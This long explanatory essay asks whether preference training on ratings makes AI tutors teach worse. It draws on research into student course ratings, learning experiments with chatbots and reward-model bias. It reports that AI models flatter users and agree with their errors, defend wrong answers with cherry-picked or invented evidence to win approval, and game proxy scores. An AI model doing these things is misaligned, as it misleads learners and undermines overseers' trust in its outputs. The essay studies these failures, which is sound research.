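For decades, the standard evidence suggested that students learn more from teachers they rate highly. It came from large courses that divide students into sections, each with its own teacher, and give everyone the same final exam. Researchers calculate the correlation between the sections' average ratings and their average exam scores. In 1981 Peter Cohen combined 68 such courses in *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* and found an average correlation of 0.43 with ratings of the instructor. Ratings therefore accounted for 18% of the differences in sections' average exam scores (0.43 squared). Cohen concluded that ratings were a valid measure of teaching, and universities cited the result for years.

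Uttl and colleagues reexamined the original studies and found that Cohen had counted each one equally, whether it had five sections or 75. More than a third had ten or fewer. With so few sections, chance can produce almost any correlation. In 1953 Bendig published two studies of introductory psychology courses with five sections each. One found a correlation of 0.89 and the other −0.80. The largest study in the literature, with 190 sections of microeconomics, found 0.04.

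Chance makes some small studies overestimate the correlation and others underestimate it. These errors would tend to cancel unless journals prefer statistically significant results. With five sections, a correlation has to be at least 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 30 sections it has to be 0.36, and with 190 only 0.14. Small studies with modest correlations are therefore likely to stay unpublished, and the small studies that are published exaggerate the link. Uttl and colleagues re-analysed Cohen's data and two later meta-analyses, by Feldman (1989) and Clayson (2009), relying on large studies or correcting for this bias.

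| Meta-analysis and type of rating | Correlation first reported | Only studies with 30 or more sections | Corrected for small-study bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, instructor overall | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Cohen, course overall | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Feldman, preparation and organisation | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Feldman, clarity | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Clayson, instructor overall | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.06 |

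Only the first of the five corrected figures is statistically significant. Uttl and colleagues also ran a new meta-analysis of every such study they could find and concluded that ratings and learning are unrelated. That conclusion depends on the correction. The uncorrected combined correlation was 0.16 or 0.23, depending on the statistical method. The corrections are also imprecise. For example, the corrected value for Cohen's course ratings could plausibly be anywhere between −0.15 and 0.35.

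A correlation near zero would mean that promoting the best-rated teachers would neither raise nor lower exam scores. The correlation at the Air Force Academy and Bocconi was negative, but only when researchers followed students into later courses, which very few have been able to do with random assignment. The section studies use the course's own final exam, and on that measure ratings were positively linked to scores at both schools.

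### The case for keeping student ratings

Students are the only people who sit through the whole course, and rating forms ask them about much besides learning. Typical questions cover whether the teacher explains clearly, organises the material, treats students fairly and is available to help. These things matter in themselves, and exam scores can miss them. A teacher who humiliates students or never answers their questions has failed them, even if they do as well in the exam as they otherwise would have.

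*Students' Evaluations of University Teaching* (Marsh, 2007), a leading defence of ratings, argues that test scores are too narrow a standard. It cites research relating ratings to students' motivation, their plans to continue in the subject, the views of former students and the judgements of trained classroom observers. *Making Sense of Today's Use of Student Evaluations of Teaching (SET)* (Graf, 2023) replies to Uttl that effective teaching can be defined by students' engagement or satisfaction as well as by their test results. For example, a student who enjoys a first course in statistics and takes two more may end up knowing more statistics than one who scored higher but took no more.

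Defenders can also cite Wright and Jenkins-Guarnieri (2011), who combined nine meta-analyses covering 193 studies and found a small-to-medium overall effect. But a summary of meta-analyses inherits their biases, so it doesn't answer the objection about small studies. The broader defence is stronger. It justifies asking students about clarity and respect, and even Uttl and colleagues regard ratings as uncontroversial when teachers use them only as feedback. But this defence doesn't justify treating a high rating as evidence that students learned more.

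### Did ratings change how teachers teach and grade?

The counterpart of tuning a model would be teachers changing in order to raise their ratings, and the evidence on that is much thinner.

Michele Pellizzari, one of the Bocconi researchers, told the radio station KALW (2014) that student ratings may measure, and therefore motivate, the opposite of good teaching. Cook et al. (2024) also argue that ratings can encourage poor practice, though they think the data have some value. Deslauriers and colleagues cite a survey of physics teachers in which a third of those who tried active teaching eventually went back to lectures, many of them because students complained. Many of them, then, gave up a more effective method because students disliked it, though complaints aren't the same as ratings.

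Braga and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Krautmann and Sander, which found that teachers who gave higher grades received better ratings even when their students had learned the same amount. Many researchers regard this as a main cause of grade inflation. There is also anecdotal evidence from Bocconi, where teachers of the core statistics course normally marked the exams of randomly chosen classes instead of their own. In the one year they marked their own classes' exams, average grades rose substantially. This shows that teachers can be lenient with their own students, but their motive could as easily have been kindness, or a wish to make their teaching look successful, as better ratings.

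None of this isolates the effect of ratings. To do that, researchers would need to compare similar teachers whose careers did and did not depend on ratings, or the same teachers before and after a university began to use them. Carrell and West found that a professor's value added hardly varied from one year to the next, which is slight evidence against a rapid drift. But they weren't looking for a response to ratings, and seven years of data from a military academy may be poorly suited to detecting one.

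Ratings could still change the teaching students receive, even if no individual teacher changes. In Braga and colleagues' model, each teacher has a fixed style, and the danger is that a university will hire and promote those who drill, so that they make up a growing share of the staff. Preference training does something similar when it takes the kinds of answers a model already writes and makes the higher-scoring ones more common.

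### How course ratings differ from ratings of AI answers

Students who rate a course have spent months in it. They have usually done homework and perhaps sat a midterm exam, so they have some evidence of what they can do alone. A rater comparing two AI answers typically decides within minutes, without such evidence. The Harvard survey is closer to this situation than an end-of-course form is, because students filled it in at the end of a single class, before the test. It is also where students' sense of learning and their scores most clearly diverged. The Harvard course ratings suggest that experience of a method gradually corrects first impressions. If so, people who rate single answers don't get enough experience for that to happen.

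Other differences make the precedent less alarming. University teachers set exams that count or prepare students for them, and the Bocconi model depends on students wanting a good grade for little work. A paid contractor rating an explanation of fractions has no grade at stake and no work to avoid beyond reading the answers, and so has one less reason to prefer drilling. A student using the assistant to finish homework, however, has much the same motive as the Bocconi students. Course ratings are also affected by the timetable, the workload and even the weather, most of which stay the same when someone compares two answers to one question.

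Ratings can change an AI assistant faster than they change teaching. A teacher gets ratings once a term and may ignore them, and a university may take years to decide on a promotion. A developer can collect thousands of comparisons between answers and tune the assistant on them directly. If people also tend to prefer AI answers that teach them less, even a weak tendency could therefore influence an assistant more than student ratings have influenced lecturers.

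## Do people misjudge what they learn from AI answers?

Students can misjudge how much they learn from lecturers. To find out whether people make the same mistake with AI, researchers have to ask them how much they learned with an AI assistant and then test what they can do without it. Few studies have done both, and their results conflict.

Three studies suggest that people misjudge what they learn from AI answers. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with versions that made users do more of the thinking. *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (Yong, Estey and Nacenta, 2026) compared an AI assistant with a human tutor and an animated display in a second-year computing course. The largest study, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm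 Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), gave high-school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics.

Learners in two other experiments judged their learning more accurately. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, compared written explanations with an AI tutor that asks questions. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, allowed some undergraduates to use AI for an assignment on an unfamiliar topic and forbade others to use it.

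| Study | Learners | Comparison | What learners reported | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleftheriou and colleagues | 85, mostly students | Standard chatbot / one that asks users to explain back | Understanding 4.65 / 4.32 out of 5 | 1.90 / 2.36 out of 3 |
| Yong and colleagues | 12 students | AI / human tutor / animation | Confidence up 8.8 / 6.5 / 10.5 points on a 133-point scale | 4.4 / 5.6 / 5.4 out of 10 |
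| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 high-school students | GPT-4 during practice / no AI | No loss of learning | 17% lower with GPT-4 |
| Asher and colleagues | 400 adults | Guiding questions / explanations | Felt better prepared by 0.52 SD with questions | 0.24 SD higher with questions |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | AI allowed / forbidden | About equal knowledge | 0.28 SD higher with AI at once, 0.21 SD after a week |

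### Feeling sure after a complete answer

Eleftheriou and colleagues built four versions of a chatbot and randomly assigned each participant to one. The standard version answered questions in full, much as ChatGPT normally does. Another explained an idea, asked the user to explain it back and corrected any mistakes. The other two raised counterarguments or gave hints while holding back the solution. Participants had 6 to 8 minutes to understand an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding and answered an open question, which a researcher graded.

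Users of the standard chatbot felt almost certain that they understood the concept but earned only 63% of the marks on it, while those who had to explain it back felt slightly less sure and earned 79%. The difference was larger on the puzzle, where users of the standard chatbot averaged 1.40 out of 4 and those who got hints scored 1.14 SD higher. One user said that the standard chatbot "simplifies things so it goes faster" and that you don't use many brain cells with it.

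The earlier experiments on word pairs and zippers suggest why. People find out which parts of an idea they couldn't have produced themselves when they explain it back, but not when they only read it.

However, each version had only about 21 users. The differences in marks on the concept could be due to chance, and on the puzzle only the version with hints clearly beat the standard one. The gap in how well people felt they understood was a third of a point. The standard chatbot also wrote longer answers than the others and lacked their buttons for summaries and quizzes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving a complete answer. The study gives good evidence that hints helped with the puzzle, but much weaker evidence that people felt surest when they had learned least.

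Yong and colleagues studied fewer people in more detail. Their 12 students each came to three 90-minute sessions, with a new algorithm and a different source of help each time. The help came from a human tutor (one of the researchers), Microsoft's Copilot (running a model of about GPT-4's ability) or VisuAlgo, a website that animates algorithms. In each session the students watched a lecture, tried to program the algorithm with help and then took a quiz without help. They filled in a questionnaire about their confidence with algorithms before the lecture and after the quiz.

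Students scored lowest on the quiz after using Copilot, yet their confidence rose more than it did with the tutor. Yong and colleagues estimate a 97% probability that the tutor led to higher scores than Copilot, a fairly firm result for such a small study. They estimate only an 82% probability that Copilot raised confidence more than the tutor, which they treat as inconclusive. The animation raised confidence most, and students scored nearly as well with it as with the tutor, so high confidence was not always misplaced.

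Copilot's answers may not explain the low scores either. Three of the 12 students never consulted it during their AI session, although the overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers excluded sessions in which students hadn't used the available help. Copilot always gave useful answers to questions about syntax, but its replies to 8 of the 18 other requests didn't help the student make progress. Students usually read the code in a reply first and ignored the explanation. They also seem to have had some sense of how well they were learning, because those who used Copilot more gained less confidence. One student who had asked it to write a whole function apologised for "doing no learning".

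### A loss that students didn't notice

Bastani and colleagues studied far more students and found a clear loss in learning. Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot (GPT Base), a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld solutions (GPT Tutor), or a textbook and notes. Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than with the textbook and notes, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the students then took an exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group.

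Anyone who saw only the practice scores would have overestimated how much both chatbots helped, and the students seem to have made a similar mistake. Many who had GPT Base asked it for solutions and copied them, but they didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam as a result. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes the students who used AI, including the high achievers, as overly optimistic about their learning. Teachers made the opposite mistake and tended to dismiss what AI could offer.

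This is the strongest evidence that people can learn less with AI without realising it, but it is less direct evidence about which of two answers people would prefer. The comparison was between having a chatbot and not having one, and a student who copies a solution may learn little because they skip the practice, however well the solution reads. Someone who reads the polished explanation of dividing by a fraction and then works through the exercises alone still gets that practice.

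### When guiding questions teach more and feel better

Asher and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to the choice between that explanation and the question about quarter-pizzas. They recruited adults online and kept only those who couldn't turn a simple description of a fence into an equation. These participants then practised on three harder versions. In one, 500 feet of fencing goes round an x-by-y rectangular yard with a 10-foot gap for a gate, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

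Participants were randomly assigned to four groups, each of which got a different kind of feedback after each attempt. One group saw only the correct equation. Another also saw a ready-made explanation, and a third got the same explanation plus a few sentences from an AI about their own mistake. The fourth group chatted with a Socratic AI tutor, which asked guiding questions. If a participant still hadn't found the equation after six replies, the tutor gave it to them.

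One participant wrote x + 2y = 500 for the yard. The tutor asked what the total would be with no gate, then how the gate changed it, and then whether the gate took up the whole side or only 10 feet of it. The participant then wrote the correct equation.

Participants who got questions scored 9 percentage points higher than those who got explanations on test problems that resembled the practice ones. They had also felt better prepared before the test. They found the session more interesting and less frustrating, even though it took them an average of 13 minutes instead of about seven. Asher and colleagues had predicted, in a plan registered before they collected data, that the questions would teach no more than explanations and feel more burdensome. Training this tutor on participants' ratings would have pushed it towards asking questions, the more effective method.

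The gain in learning is less certain than the gain in satisfaction. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and the test came minutes after the practice. The Socratic group did no better on two further problems, one that needed a skill they hadn't practised and one that combined several skills. They also spent nearly twice as long on the material, so people who got explanations might have caught up if they had spent the extra time practising.

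### Learning more with ordinary AI access

Contractor and Reyes gave their students, all at Middlebury College in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About 70% of those allowed to use AI did so, nearly always through ChatGPT. All students then took a short test without help. A week later they came back for a longer test, which measured retention, and a second essay, again without help. The researchers hadn't told them to expect either.

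The students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second, a week later. Some of them broke the rules on the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it lowers the effect on that test from 0.28 SD to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, but the difference was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068).

Right after studying, both groups rated their knowledge at just under 5 out of 10, so the students with AI access didn't notice that they had learned more. After the second test, each student estimated how many answers they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. Students who had been allowed AI estimated its benefit at 3.0 percentage points on average, close to the measured 3.9, while those who hadn't been allowed it estimated 25.5 points.

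The first group was accurate on average, but individual students may not have been. The measured effect is also imprecise and could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 8 points, so a guess of 6 would have looked reasonable too. But using AI clearly didn't make these students overconfident. Both groups underestimated their scores, expecting to get about 38% right when the average was 51%.

The results also depended on what students used AI for. Most users asked it to explain things, and a week later they were still somewhat ahead of the students without AI. But 9% of users had it do the work. Graders rated this group's first essays 1.5 SD above those of students without AI, but the group's second essays, which they wrote alone, were no better. Students chose how to use AI, so the two groups of users may have differed to begin with. Still, the pattern helps explain how ordinary chatbots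 could raise scores at Middlebury and lower them in Turkey, where many students copied solutions.

### Misleading ratings and uninformative ratings

People can fail to recognise which answers teach them more without preferring the ones that teach them less. Suppose the question about quarter-pizzas teaches more than the polished explanation. Tuning favours neither answer if raters split evenly, but it favours the explanation if most of them choose it. Raters could also choose for reasons unrelated to learning, such as convenience. Tuning would then make some answers better for learning and others worse, with no overall trend.

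The Harvard physics students' ratings were misleading in this sense, and the ratings of understanding in Eleftheriou and colleagues' concept task show a slight tendency in the same direction. Their other questionnaires seem closer to the feedback a thumbs-up button collects, because users rated how much they trusted the chatbot and liked using it. These ratings hardly differed between versions, even though the version with hints led to much better marks on the puzzle. A developer relying on these ratings would have had no reason to choose or reject the version with hints.

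In most of the other mismatches, people also failed to notice a difference. The Turkish students didn't notice a loss, and the Middlebury students didn't notice a gain when they rated their own knowledge. Training on such ratings wouldn't steer a model away from good teaching, but if another part of training did, the ratings wouldn't prevent it.

Asher and colleagues also compared everyone who got some form of explanation, including the Socratic group, with those who saw only the correct equation. The results look like a mismatch, because people who got explanations rated the feedback 0.45 SD more helpful and felt 0.33 SD better prepared but didn't score significantly higher on any part of the test.

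The Socratic group raised these figures, so written explanations alone had a smaller advantage. The reported results imply an advantage of about 0.34 SD for helpfulness, 0.16 SD for feeling prepared and 0.1 SD on problems like the practice ones. The last two are too small for an experiment of this size to distinguish from zero. So people found explanations more helpful than bare answers, but they may not have misjudged how well prepared they were. Adding comments on people's own mistakes did not significantly change the ratings or the scores.

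Two studies that didn't test learning show how much people's ratings of an AI tool can depend on the wording of the question. In one, *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues, 2026), 18 students wrote unit tests, short programs that check whether other code works. Ten used general assistants such as ChatGPT, which could write the tests for them. Eight used TestCompass, which pointed out what they hadn't tested but left them to write the tests. The general assistants scored much higher for helpfulness (4.7 out of 5, compared with 3.3), but the two groups were about equally willing to recommend the tool they had used (3.6 and 3.4). Three of the ten who used a general assistant rated it highly for helpfulness but gave it a low score for recommendation.

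Most measures of the students' work did not differ significantly between the groups, but the students had help while working, so these measures reflect performance rather than learning. Fang and colleagues never tested what the students could do alone. TestCompass users spent 73% of their time on the first task working on the tests themselves, compared with 32% for the other group. That might have taught them more, but students in both groups rated their knowledge at 3.0 out of 5 before and after. The study therefore shows only that an assistant can seem helpful to people who don't think it taught them anything.

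In the other study, *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (Chen, Molnar and colleagues, 2025), 41 university instructors asked two chatbots for advice about a problem in their own teaching, spending up to ten minutes with each. A Socratic chatbot asked short questions, and a narrative one gave long lists of suggestions. More instructors preferred the narrative chatbot (21, compared with 13), but when they described what they had learned, more of them credited the Socratic one (18, compared with 13). Instructors credited the chatbot they preferred in only 39% of cases. With these totals, preference and credit would have matched about a third of the time even if they were unrelated.

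Instructors' preferences were therefore almost unrelated to which chatbot they thought had taught them something. Several wanted quick solutions, and the narrative chatbot gave more of them. The two chatbots also ran on different models, so they differed in more than style. The study measured only perceived learning, because instructors reported what they had learned and no test checked those reports.

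Developers could ask raters which answer taught them more, instead of which they prefer. This would probably change the data, but it might not make it more accurate, since the Harvard students misjudged their learning when asked that kind of question.

### Why the results may differ

Nobody has tested the possible explanations against one another, but the experiments differ in ways that could matter. One difference is whether the learner's effort ends in success. In Asher and colleagues' study, the tutor's questions led participants to the correct equation after 64% of their mistakes. Each mistake corrected this way was associated with a test score 0.41 SD higher, 0.43 SD less frustration and a stronger feeling of being prepared. These participants had good evidence that they were learning, because they had just solved a problem they had first got wrong. At Harvard, by contrast, the instructor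 supplied the solution after students had tried the problem.

The question about quarter-pizzas would work in the same way for the student dividing fractions. A student who works out that three pizzas contain 12 quarters, and sees that they multiplied by four to get there, has a reason to feel they have understood something, while one who gets stuck is only frustrated. This would explain why effort sometimes lowers ratings and sometimes raises them. However, the figures for corrected mistakes are correlations within the Socratic group, and quicker learners probably corrected more mistakes and would have scored higher anyway. Researchers could separate the effect of correcting mistakes from that of being a quicker learner only by randomly choosing some conversations to stop before the learner reached the answer.

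When people are asked to judge their learning probably matters as well. Asher and colleagues' participants judged their preparation after attempting three problems and finding out how they did. On the concept task, users of the standard chatbot could rate their understanding after only reading. *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (2025) offers a little more evidence, from a session that taught students how to prompt an AI in ways that help them learn. Before the session, students' confidence in this skill was not significantly correlated with their scores on a test of it (r = −0.15). Afterwards the correlation was 0.54. The samples were small, though, and these correlations concern skill at prompting rather than knowledge of the course material.

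Practice and testing don't always make people's confidence match what they have learned. In Yong and colleagues' study, students reported their confidence after the quiz, and it still rose more with Copilot than with the tutor, even though the tutor had taught them better.

Accuracy also depends on who is judging. At Middlebury, the students who had just been allowed to use AI for the assignment judged its benefit well, while the others overestimated it more than sixfold. General inexperience with AI can't explain this, since over 80% of the college's students already used it. A paid rater who reads an explanation of fractions without needing to learn from it is somewhat like the students who weren't allowed AI and had to imagine how much it would have helped.

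Raters' backgrounds can also affect which style they prefer. In the study by Chen and colleagues, instructors with at least three years' experience mostly rated the narrative chatbot higher for practical guidance, while those who were optimistic about AI tended to rate the Socratic one higher for making them reflect. The preferred style could therefore depend on which kind of instructor a developer mainly recruited.

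The age of the models is a less convincing explanation. Asher and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is much newer than the GPT-4 the Turkish students used, and a better model may well ask better questions. But Contractor and Reyes found a benefit with GPT-4o, which is also old by now.

People may judge better once they have tried both options, but the evidence is mixed. After their last session, Yong and colleagues' students ranked all three kinds of help and put the human tutor first, which matched their quiz scores but not their gains in confidence. They still ranked Copilot above the animation, even though they had scored higher with the animation. In the experiments by Kornell and Bjork and at Harvard, people also tried both methods, and most misjudged which one taught them more. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers believed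 afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down by 19%.

Trying both methods may help only when people can tell which results came from which. Yong and colleagues' students had a separate session and quiz for each kind of help, which would have made this easier. Raters in preference training normally get no such results. None of these experiments had people choose between two written AI answers, as raters do, and then tested other learners on each.

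## Does training on ratings pass the gap on to the model?

Preference training applies raters' judgements to every question a model answers, so even a small error in those judgements could affect a lot of teaching. The argument that preference training makes a model teach worse has four premises: raters reward fluency more than its benefit to learning justifies, the reward model reproduces that preference, tuning makes high-scoring answers more common, and the more fluent of the answers a model could give teach less.

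The first three premises can all be true without students learning any less. Raters might choose the polished explanation of dividing by a fraction only because it reads well. If it also teaches slightly better than the alternatives, tuning on their choices will help students by accident. Most research on rating-trained models concerns reward models and tuning, but the argument depends most on whether fluent answers teach less.

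### Choosing the best of 16 answers

A simple model shows how the premises combine. Suppose raters' choices imply this reward for each answer:

reward = w_L × L + w_F × F

L is how much students learn from the answer, and F is its fluency. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average of the answers the model might give to that question. The weights w_L and w_F set how strongly each affects the reward. The correlation between fluency and learning across those possible answers is ρ, which is negative if more fluent answers tend to teach less.

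The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 SD above the mean. Learning then changes by 1.77 times the correlation between reward and learning:

change in L = 1.77 × (w_L + w_F × ρ) ÷ √(w_L² + w_F² + 2 × w_L × w_F × ρ)

The table uses invented weights of 0.3 for learning and 1 for fluency, so raters respond to both but mostly to fluency.

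| ρ between fluency and learning | Correlation of reward with learning | Change in learning | Change in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.23 | −0.40 SD | +1.69 SD |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 | +1.68 SD |
| 0 | 0.29 | +0.51 SD | +1.69 SD |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | +0.94 SD | +1.71 SD |

Fluency rises by about 1.7 SD in every row, so nobody could tell from the style of the answers whether students were learning more or less. Learning falls only if w_L + w_F × ρ is below zero, which with these weights means a ρ below −0.3. A mild tendency for fluent answers to teach less doesn't reduce learning, because raters also give some weight to learning. If they gave it none, any negative ρ would reduce it. Choosing from more answers makes the change larger but doesn't reverse it. At a ρ of −0.5, learning falls by 0.23 SD with four candidates and 0.53 SD with 64.

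Even where selecting by ratings improves learning, it may do so much less than selecting directly by learning. Selecting directly would raise learning by 1.77 SD, but selecting by ratings raises it by only 0.51 SD when ρ is zero.

The SDs in the table measure how much answers to the same question differ from one another, and those differences may be small. In the experiment by Asher and colleagues, guiding questions raised learners' scores by 0.24 SD more than explanations did. If half of a model's answers were guiding questions, half were explanations, and nothing else about them affected learning, the SD of their teaching value would be 0.12 SD of learners' scores. A fall of 0.40 SD among answers would then lower a student's score by about 0.05 SD, which is around the upper limit of what Kraft calls a small effect.

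Developers usually tune a model instead of choosing among its answers each time, but the condition for harm is much the same. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that tuning makes any trait of an answer more common if, among the starting model's answers, the trait has a positive covariance with an exponential function of the reward. When tuning is light, the trait's covariance with the reward itself predicts whether the trait becomes more or less common. For learning in this example, that covariance is w_L + w_F × ρ, the same quantity that determines the best-of-16 result.

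The proof also shows where the simple model could go wrong. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, and under strong tuning a few answers with extremely high scores can outweigh all the rest, so a trait that lowers the reward on average can still spread. Tuning also has little variation to work on if the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of answer.

### Do raters reward ease for its own sake?

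The lecture experiments support the first premise for human teachers. In the one-minute videos, students rated the smooth lecturer far higher than the halting one, although recall didn't differ significantly between the two. In the model's terms, w_F was well above zero.

Written AI answers may be different, because few of them are halting. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people rated explanations of why a system had recommended something to a user. Ratings rose with the number of words (a correlation of 0.46) and fell with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for text with short words and sentences. So the raters didn't simply reward easy reading. They may have taken length as a sign of substance, although the kind of explanation they liked best included descriptions of user preferences and system functions that couldn't have been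 accurate.

A readability formula measures only part of fluency, since a long, clearly structured explanation can be easier to follow than a terse one. But the result still gives reason to doubt that raters always want the easiest text. They may want text that looks thorough, which is a different error and could affect learning differently.

It is also unclear how much weight raters give to learning itself. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that preference training works well when people can judge success immediately, and they give explaining something clearly as an example. A rater can see whether an explanation of fractions is clear, but not whether the student will be able to divide fractions next week.

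### What reward models pick up from raters

Reward models learn superficial preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that they often favour longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing useful, and can favour bulleted lists where prose would suit the question better. The paper suggests that the preference for length may come from the training data, in which longer answers tend to be more comprehensive. Preferring longer answers is therefore roughly right for the raters' examples but fails when an answer is merely padded. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text can also affect scores.

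The direction of the bias can differ between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones on school mathematics problems, where a random choice would be right half the time.

| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
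| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, did much better when the correct answer was verbose, as would be expected from a model biased towards length. The other four did better when the correct answer was concise. A developer who assumed that every reward model overvalues length would correct most of these in the wrong direction.

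Public votes contain similar conflicts between style and preference. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes from users, who put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. To test reward models, *BiasReducer* (2026) selected Arena votes in which the user preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that has simply learned from the average vote to favor longer answers will get these cases wrong.

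None of this research isolates fluency. One benchmark in *BiasReducer* covers seven kinds of superficial bias: length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. An explanation that is easy to take in may well score higher on several of them. The evidence shows that reward models can learn a superficial preference if raters have one, but not that they have learned to prefer fluent explanations.

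### Agreement that people like

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them, is the best-studied case of a trait that people like but that can harm them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, those who got sycophantic answers about a conflict with another person became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

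The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again. In an open letter to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Whether the model's tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to how people judged their own fault. The harm therefore came from what the model endorsed rather than from its tone, which makes this case different from fluency.

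Cheng and colleagues compared finished models with people, so they did not measure how much of the sycophancy came from preference training. Shapira and colleagues tested that link more directly. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. For about 30 to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed with the error scored higher on average.

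They then used the same reward models to choose the best of N answers from an ordinary assistant. A larger N made the assistant agree with errors more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others, as the covariance predicted. If fluency behaves similarly, tuning on ratings could improve teaching on some topics and harm it on others.

Sycophancy can teach students a wrong rule, as when a student asks whether you flip the first fraction and the model says yes. A developer can catch that error by checking the answer. But checking for errors would not distinguish the polished explanation from the question about quarter-pizzas, because both are correct.

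### Approval without correctness

Earlier experiments on approval and correctness used small models that are now well out of date, so they are mainly of historical interest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer about a long passage was right, or ten minutes to check a program. Preference-style tuning raised the share of outputs they approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed the share that were correct. After tuning, people accepted wrong answers about 24 points more often on passages and about 18 points more often on programs.

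The tuned model had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, but its programs became less readable. In training, programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which the researchers used to imitate how people check code. Tuning for approval favours whatever passes the particular check, so its effect on style varies.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar split. After tuning, more than 80% of answers received an evaluator's top rating, but misleading language became more common. In a shopping test, this included empty rhetoric, meaning fluent text that adds little or nothing. This is closer to the worry about explanations, since empty text is unlikely to teach much. But the study didn't test learning, and a polished explanation of fractions isn't necessarily empty.

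### When the score rises and the teaching gets worse

A reward is a measurable proxy for the outcome that developers want. Tuning can push a model towards answers for which the reward no longer tracks that outcome, even if it did for the model's original answers. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, show how this can happen in teaching, with a score based on theories of learning rather than on ratings.

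Researchers asked a leading model to plan five activities for each of 2,000 imagined learners. For each activity, the model made five choices, such as how much support to give and how complex the content should be. The researchers scored the plans from −1 to +1 by comparing each choice with the learner's situation, including whether the learner was a beginner and whether they worked alone. They then tuned an open model to improve the lowest-scoring plans, and the average score for these plans rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But the average rating from 31 trained educators, who didn't know which plans came from the tuned model, fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

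The score treated each choice separately and took the average, so repeating the best choice in all five activities maximised it. The tuned model did this in every case. A beginner would have received a beginner's support in every activity, however much they had learned along the way. The educators noticed the repetition, but the score did not account for it. Adding the learner's progress to the score narrowed the disagreement with the educators but did not reverse it.

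The study shows that a developer can't avoid over-optimisation merely by replacing ratings with a score grounded in education research. In this case, human ratings revealed the problem. Educators' ratings aren't test results, though, so the study doesn't prove that students would have learned less.

Tuning a model directly can also give different results from those best-of-N selection would predict. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) studied a mental-health chatbot with simulated users. Choosing replies only for user agreement gave 95% of the predicted gain in returning users that came from choosing for a balanced mix of 26 signals. But choosing for such signals of approval also made the simulated users write shorter messages and disclose less, so their apparent drop in distress was misleading.

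When the researchers used the balanced mix for reinforcement learning, the chatbot's turns grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. Users' agreement and insight fell, although the reward counted both as good. Best-of-N can choose only from answers that the starting model already writes, but reinforcement learning can lead the model to write answers that nobody examined when designing the reward. Tuning could therefore do more harm than the −0.40 SD found at a ρ of −0.5, and it might not help even at a ρ of 0.3, where the figure was +0.94 SD.

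### Removing one bias at a time

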